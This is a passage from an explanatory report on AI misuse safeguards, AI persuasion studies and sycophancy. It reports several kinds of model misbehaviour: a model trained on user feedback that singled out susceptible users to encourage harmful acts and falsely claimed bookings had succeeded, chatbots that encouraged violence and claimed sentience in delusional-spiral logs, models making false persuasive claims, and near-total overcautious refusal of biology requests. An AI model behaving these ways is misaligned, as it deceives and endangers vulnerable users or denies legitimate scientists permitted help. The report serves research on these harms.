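Catching more of the dangerous conversations would hardly change this, because a classifier that caught all 100 would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real rises substantially only if the false alarm rate falls or dangerous conversations make up more of the conversations screened.

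A second stage checks only the conversations the first has flagged and can dismiss most of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 94 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 48% are real. If a human reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, review time falls from about 840 hours to 16, but the system now misses six dangerous conversations instead of one.

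That improvement is probably overstated. Many of the 10,000 false alarms will come from virologists and toxicologists whose questions look dangerous to any classifier, so they are not a random sample of harmless conversations. If the second stage wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, fewer than 9% of the final alarms would be real. A second stage adds less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the first. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers.

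Anthropic's system uses its second stage mainly to save computing. If each exchange counts as one conversation, its probe would pass 550,000 of the ten million to the second stage, and the system would refuse 5,000. Even if those 5,000 included all 100 dangerous conversations, only 2% of the refusals would be correct. Nobody outside the company can calculate the true percentage of correct refusals without knowing how common dangerous conversations are, and even the company could only estimate that from the ones it finds.

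A provider may reasonably accept that 98% of flags are false alarms when the only consequence is a refused answer. But a flag alone doesn't justify banning a user, let alone reporting them to the police. Those steps require human review and evidence from more than one conversation.

### The same question from a scientist

The calculation so far treats each conversation as either dangerous or harmless. In biology, the same conversation can be either, depending on who is asking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists cannot make without growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. An expert can tell that an answer about such work could help someone cause harm, but the text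 may not show whether the person asking intends to. If a classifier is meant to detect people who intend harm, the base rate is even lower than that of dangerous content.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Claude Fable 5, choosing a broad filter over delaying the model by weeks or months. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI, a company that tests models, asked biology and cybersecurity questions, nearly 100% were refused.

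In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't report how often it misses such content. The 85% fall therefore measures how much more useful the model became, but not whether it also became less safe. The fall also shows that the 0.05% refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5 can't be used to predict how much a stricter filter on a more capable model will hinder its users.

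Providers cannot tell from the text who is asking, so both companies have begun to vet users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research gives vetted organisations answers that its filters would otherwise block, though not the highest-risk kinds. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a similar programme that the company is setting up with the US government. The programme has enrolled its first participants, but other professional biologists still cannot use the Fable models for their research. Vetting should let providers refuse fewer legitimate scientists, but someone may steal a vetted account, or a scientist with real credentials may have bad intentions.

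### What the provider cannot see

A user can also ask for a dangerous procedure in parts, each harmless on its own. OpenAI raises this problem for cyberattacks, where a user may combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. The same could happen in biology. A monitor that judges one exchange at a time will not detect the danger, and if the user spreads the questions over several companies' chatbots, no company sees all of them.

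Connecting the parts requires a record of past conversations, which many business customers do not want a provider to keep. Anthropic plans to let these customers store the data in cloud systems they control, an arrangement meant to protect their privacy while still allowing Anthropic to detect misuse. Until that is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without data retention.

Filters can also be evaded, and Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

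When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer cannot monitor these private conversations or stop them by closing an account. The published model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever runs it can alter this behavior.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do without filters. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filter off. These versions scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI could switch the filter back on because GPT-5.5 runs on servers it controls. The developer of an openly released model with the same knowledge could not switch a filter back on in copies people had already downloaded.

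## How far a model told to persuade can change beliefs and actions

Filters of this kind look for knowledge that a harmful act requires, so they would have found nothing to block in Joel's conversations. His app gave him no instructions, but by the end of the month he wanted something he had not wanted before. Such a change is easiest to measure when researchers give a model a goal in advance, such as winning support for a policy, and then check whether people's views or actions shifted towards it. Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion therefore concerns models told to persuade.

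### How a persuasive conversation works

Whoever runs the model gives it an instruction, hidden from the user, that names the position to argue for and sometimes the method. The user states an opinion and gives reasons, and the model replies to them. Suppose a woman opposes a new reservoir because it would flood farmland. The writer of a leaflet has to guess her objection, but a model can respond to it directly with the number of farms affected, the compensation on offer and the cost of the last drought. If she then says that she doesn't trust the water company, the model can address that too. Each reply adds more claims, and she will probably check few of them.

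Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the group's average was 10 points higher than the control group's, not that one person in ten changed sides.

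Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further by talking with them than by showing them a 200-word message it had written. Some of that gain may come from length, since a conversation of seven exchanges is much longer than 200 words. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Facts mattered more than personal details

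Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive, despite the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to their personalities and politics. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Every model could read what the participant wrote during the chat, so answering a person's objections may still help, but a profile seems to add little to that.

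The style of argument mattered more. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking sympathetic questions and listening) did worse than the basic instruction, though both have a good reputation among political campaigners.

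The researchers counted the claims that a fact-checker could test and found that strategies with more claims were more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Other parts of the study also support the link. For example, when the researchers changed how a model was trained, its persuasiveness and its number of claims tended to rise together.

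One of those training methods also matters for the openly released models that no developer can monitor. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a program that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program picked the most promising. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

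Accuracy fell as the models made more claims. Of the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, mostly by automated means, 81% were accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop.

The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make things up, it produced slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In those conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them false.

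Information can therefore be the means of persuasion, which makes the two routes to harm harder to distinguish. A fact belongs to the information route when it helps someone carry out an act, and to the persuasion route when it helps convince them that the act is right. Joel's app could have pushed him in the same direction with accurate statistics on how rarely formal complaints succeed.

It also makes the persuasion harder to call rational, because a person who receives 22 claims in nine minutes has almost no time to examine them. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, the false claims are manipulative, but a one-sided selection of true claims is harder to classify.

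### Against debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The models included ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held around 10,000 or more canvassing conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

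Everyone argued by text with strangers, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Laypeople who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
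| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 |

Forty-three of the debaters had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could question it, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but the resulting gain of 1 point was not statistically significant.

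The AI normally replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the coached debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the gap in persuasion closed (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of *accurate* claims. Participants' sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (r = 0.05).

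The AI's advantage thus seems to come from how much it writes, and so to depend on the setting. The participants were willing to read nearly 300 words at a time, and the software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text. The experiments didn't test spoken conversation, which would slow the AI down, or persuasion by a friend or a doctor, who might have an influence that a stranger lacks.

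Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation seems able to have a small effect that lasts for months.

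### From opinions to actions

A person can come to agree with something without acting on it, and an attack requires action. In the last of these four experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

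Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these increases, not the total amounts given. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is more certain. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

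Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, examined whether the same conversations that change people's opinions also lead them to act. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, they asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

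The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures in either experiment. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither statistically significant. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A moderate correlation could have gone undetected because there were so few strategies and their effects on signing were so similar, but it would still be unwise to predict actions from opinion scores.

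The two effects also seem to occur in different people. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while actions increased mainly among those who already did. This is relevant to Joel, who by the end of the month was already convinced that the manager had wronged him but had not yet acted on his grievance.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

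None of these experiments separated manipulation from other persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so with Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with a total of 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, investment and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of about equal size. One group talked to a model that was given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative tactics to achieve it. Another talked to a model given only the goal. The control group used no AI and instead turned over six information cards on a screen. The cards were also slanted, so the experiments compare conversation with one-sided reading rather than with no persuasion at all. This is a tougher baseline than the non-political chats used in the other studies.

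In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the investment experiments, it promoted either a safe fund or a risky one. In the health experiments, it promoted one of two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint to the model's side, and as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved in the model's direction. They then offered each participant two chances to act. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other was to donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake it on the chosen investment strategy,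 or give it up for a trial of the supplement.

The study reports each outcome as an odds ratio against the cards. Combining the three countries, the statistically significant differences were as follows:

| Subject | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the AI beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | None |
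| Investment | Both beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | Both beat the cards | None | Both beat the cards |
| Health | The version given only a goal did *worse* than the cards | The version told to manipulate beat the cards and the other version | None | None |

The AI therefore increased commitments of money only in the investment experiments, and even there manipulation may not be the reason. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people understand the technical details better than the cards did, and someone who understands a strategy may reasonably be more willing to put money into it. They call their measure *persuasive* efficacy because it cannot distinguish people the model manipulated from people it convinced with good reasons.

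The lack of an effect on political donations is compatible with the Save the Children result if persuading people to give requires talking about giving. The DeepMind models were told to change people's views of a policy, and participants were asked for money afterwards, on behalf of an organisation they had never heard of. Claude was told to raise money for a famous charity. The comparison groups also differed.

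The model may have struggled to outperform the cards on health because they presented reviews from supposed focus groups. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its training makes it cautious about health.

### More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies under one instruction and 8.8% under the other. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

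These figures come only from the policy experiments. Manipulative tactics were more than three times as frequent in one version as in the other, but no outcome differed significantly between the two. In the other topics, ordering the model to manipulate made a clear difference only to whether people's beliefs about investments grew stronger and whether their beliefs about supplements flipped. How often a model manipulates is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences people. A company that halved its model's manipulative replies could not assume that it had halved the model's influence.

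The researchers used 499 replies from 271 conversations to develop and assess the language model that counted the tactics. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels for these replies, and experts and the research team supplied others. The researchers checked the model only on policy conversations, so they did not use it on the other subjects. If the model missed subtle tactics in both versions, the true rates would be higher than measured, and the gap between them could be wider or narrower.

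Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to be swayed by the model in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to be swayed when the model maligned an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings, for instance by suggesting they could not trust the information around them. These results come from a correction the researchers published after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

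The correlations do not show that frightening people is ineffective. A model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, in which case fear would accompany failure without causing it. The researchers also tested many pairs of tactics and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

Results also varied by country, with India differing most from the other two. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, though their beliefs strengthened less often. As with the UK petitions, the amount people's opinions changed was a poor predictor of what they did.

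### Whether models will argue for harmful acts

A model has no reason to refuse to promote petitions or supplements. But an operator can use a model to persuade people to commit violence only if the model is willing to argue for it. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI built a test of this willingness. It uses 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to 100 indefensible statements, such as calls for mass murder or torture.

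The researchers instruct a model to argue for a statement to a user who starts out opposed to it. A second model plays the user, so the test involves no human subjects. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The judge agreed with the majority view of three human labellers 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the harmful statements. That check excluded outright refusals, which are easy to recognise.

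In the 2025 results, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 harmful statements. When the researchers asked it directly to help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its developer had evidently trained it not to assist with such crimes, but that training often did not stop it from trying to talk someone else into them.

Later models differ sharply. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the harmful statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made an attempt about 90% of the time when allowed little reasoning before answering, and about 25% of the time when allowed more. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 35% of the time.

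Google had earlier made progress on this. In August 2025, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that the researchers had told Google of their findings, and that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 already attempted harmful persuasion at least 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. The jump with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that a developer cannot count on such a safeguard carrying over from one model to the next. Newer models have since come out, so the February rates are not a current ranking of the companies.

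Inspect Evals' *APE* reran the test on three older models in March 2026, and its results roughly matched the original ones, which gives the method some independent support. On the harmful statements, GPT-4.1 tried to persuade 10% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 tried 3% of the time, and o4-mini never tried.

Kowal and colleagues measure how often a model is willing to try to persuade a simulated user. That user is also a language model, and they do not try to measure whether it changes its mind. A high rate means that a recruiter for a terrorist group could get the model to write the arguments, but researchers cannot directly test whether those arguments would convince anyone.

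Even the permissible measurements are uncertain, as Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro shows. The company found that the new model used manipulative tactics more often than earlier ones, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of a changed belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, though the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. They think the most likely explanation is that the model did become more persuasive. Their conclusion goes further than the data allow, but they are right that a study this imprecise could easily have missed a real increase.

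### From petitions to violence

Researchers cannot ethically try to persuade participants to attack someone, so they have to use harmless substitutes. These differ from violence in ways that could make them misleading.

The participants had little reason to resist. A sensible person might choose either fund, either supplement or either side of a policy debate, so the model could change their minds without having to overcome their conscience. The sums were also small. Giving away 20 pence they did not have an hour earlier risks almost nothing compared with attacking another person, which risks prison and means living with having done it. People plausibly scrutinise an argument harder when more is at stake.

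The evidence for that is thin, though. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants raise money for the cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The AI increased the number of clicks by only 2.3, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. This might mean that persuasion weakens as the effort grows, or just that clicking is a dull way to help. A better test would vary only the amount requested, for example by asking different groups to give up £1, £10 or £100. That would be ethical but expensive, and it would still test actions far less serious than violence.

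Even strong resistance would not make the risk negligible, because violence needs only a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readiness for violence follows a bell curve, and that only people more than 4 standard deviations above the average attack someone. That is about 32 people in a million. If conversations with a persuasive model moved everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation, the number would rise by half:

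1 − Φ(4.0) ≈ 0.000032

1 − Φ(3.9) ≈ 0.000048

Here Φ gives the share of people below a given point on the curve. A shift that small would be barely detectable in an experiment with a few thousand people.

The calculation assumes that the model moves everyone by the same amount. If the people closest to violence ignore the model, the number of attacks would not change. If they are more easily moved than others, as the results for people who already supported a petition might suggest, the number would rise by more than calculated. An average from a survey panel cannot show which is right, because the panel is unlikely to include more than a handful of people near the threshold.

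The stand-ins could also *understate* the danger. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a few minutes, usually about something they had not brought up themselves. Someone in distress may talk to the same system every night about what matters most to them. The effects of a single conversation had largely faded after some months, but Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase them. Joel had repeated conversations with his app for a month, although nobody had told it to persuade him of anything.

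## How a model can encourage harm without being told to

Joel's app could encourage him without a hidden goal, just by agreeing with him at first and again each time he came back with a stronger version of what he had said. The same thing can happen with harmless ideas.

### How agreement builds on itself

Suppose Dana, an accountant, tells a chatbot that she sometimes thinks of buying a canal boat and renting it to tourists, and asks whether that is silly. The chatbot replies that it isn't, and that she doesn't sound like someone who belongs at a desk. The next evening she writes that she has realised she is not a desk person, and that she has found a boat for £40,000, most of her savings. The chatbot calls this a natural next step. When she mentions that her brother thinks the mooring fees would use up the rental income, it answers that people who love us sometimes mistake their own fears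 for our limits. Nobody looks up the fees, and by Friday she is asking how to word her offer.

Dana began with a tentative idea. The chatbot endorsed it and added a flattering description of her character. The next day she repeated that description as her own view, and the chatbot treated it as a fact about her. This happens easily because a language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the third exchange, the conversation contained two endorsements of the boat and one objection, which the chatbot had already explained away.

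Many services also save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so the process can continue in a new chat. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how models responded with and without context from two weeks of real conversations with 38 users. Models tended to agree more when they had this context, and a stored profile of the user produced the largest increases. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in language models, switching off the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, though about 30% of replies on average still failed. Some of those failures may be spurious, because the model that judged the replies had access to the memories and may have counted chance agreement with them as failures.

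Simulations suggest that users and chatbots influence each other. In 300 simulated conversations with GPT-4o-mini, *Technological folie à deux* (2025) found that the user and the chatbot increased each other's paranoia. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) modelled a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. This user almost never became convinced of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but did so more often as the chatbot became more sycophantic. Because the users in both studies were programs, the results show that such a spiral is possible but not how often it happens.

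### Why training rewards agreement

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

If the people who compare replies lean even slightly towards agreement, the reward model learns that lean too. Earlier research by Sharma and colleagues found such a lean: raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with it. In an idealised version of the process, the chance of each reply changes like this:

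chance after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training a model endorses a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and that every reply endorsing the belief earns one point more than every reply correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the model agrees about 40% of the time if β is 1 and about 65% if β is 2. If the model never agreed before training, the rate would stay at zero.

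Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates, the answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Optimising for ratings therefore produces flattery on a large minority of questions, even where a correct answer exists. Dana's question had no answer that a rater could look up, which probably makes agreement even more likely to score well.

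The reason raters lean this way is less certain. They may like a reply that feels supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, as happens when a company trains on its own users' thumbs-up ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

### A model that singled out susceptible users

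Two years earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained models directly on such ratings for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used other language models to play the users and give the thumbs up or down, because working with real users would have been slow and ethically difficult. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already undergone safety training.

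In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, the model learned to claim that a failed ticket booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors.

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies and the rest preferring sound advice. The model learned to use background details about each user to tell the two groups apart. It gave appropriate answers to the 98% and encouraged harmful behavior in the 2%. In the main version, those details implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to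 identify. But the model also learned to target them without that hint.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and the trained model scored the same as the original when only 2% of users were susceptible.

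Later work supports parts of this picture. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings that real users gave to conversations with Claude. Users gave better ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted a user's value judgements or actions, but still above average when the user had come to believe something false. People may like the encouragement until they act on it, and a company that trains on ratings given in the moment would miss most of the regret. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. The study also doesn't show that any company's model has learned to target a susceptible minority, which has only been shown with simulated users.

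### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports experiments on how people react to an agreeable model. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, using three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts.

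The researchers' headline finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford University (2026), that figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It appears to be a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user in 51% of cases. Humans endorsed the user in none, because the researchers had selected only posts where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong.

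The models also endorsed the harmful act in 47% of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave only 1,432 such replies to the 6,560 statements, so the 47% is not the share of all harmful ideas that a chatbot would approve of.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict that the Reddit forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The table shows how much difference a sycophantic reply made, on scales from 1 to 7.

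| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed these effects significantly. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of participants who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeable one.

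The study compared a model that takes the user's side with one that disapproves. It had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, while agreement left them about where they started. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been right, in which case backing them did no harm. Even so, one short conversation moved people in the direction Joel went, towards more certainty and less interest in making peace, and critical replies from a chatbot can push people the other way.

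### Warmer models make more mistakes

Developers of companion apps, and increasingly of general chatbots, want their models to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how this warmth affects the content of replies. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

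The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The chance of an error rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. If the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. If the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, it was 11 points. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, the upper end of which is far above these averages.)

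To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm had an effect similar to training it to be warm, but weaker and less consistent.

The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so a developer who tested only for refusals would conclude that nothing had changed. But training a model to be warm changes which position it takes. This helps to reconcile the study with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made a message no more convincing, since they varied the tone while keeping the message's position fixed.

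Real systems may do better because companies train them more elaborately, and perhaps few people say they are sad while asking a medical question. But a lonely person talking to a companion app is likely to do something similar.

### Attachment and the pull to keep talking

A loop continues only if the user comes back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The participants felt good during the conversations, but they became no more intellectually humble or connected to the people in their lives, and dealing with other people came to feel like harder work. A friend who asks awkward questions can interrupt the loop, so a user who starts to avoid such friends loses one of the best checks on it.

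Some products also appear to try more actively to keep users. Earlier research found that companion apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when people try to end a conversation. In an invented example, an app tells a user who says goodnight that it will be lonely without her. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats outputs that steer people towards longer or repeated use as a form of manipulation distinct from outputs that distort beliefs or push a particular choice.

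*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of strong attachment. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically and whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a general chatbot rather than a companion app. A language model labelled the messages and, on a sample, agreed with the majority human label 78% of the time.

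More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The last result is only a correlation, and someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to flirt and to continue.

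The logs also contained 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper is inconsistent about how often it encouraged violence, giving 17% in one place and 33% in another. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. Although no operator had asked it to recruit anyone, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take revenge with her at his side.

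### Amplification or selection

None of this proves that chatbots make people deluded, dependent or violent. People who are already lonely or unwell may use chatbots more than others do, in which case they would be common among heavy users even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that chatbots don't change this. If 60 of the lonely people and 180 of the other 900 become heavy users, a quarter of the heavy users will be lonely (60 of 240), compared with about 5% of everyone else (40 of 760).

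One four-week trial fits this account rather well. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effect of the assignment, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The null result covers only the conditions compared, and four weeks may be too short to show an effect. Still, a survey that recorded only usage and loneliness would have made it look as if the chatbot caused the loneliness.

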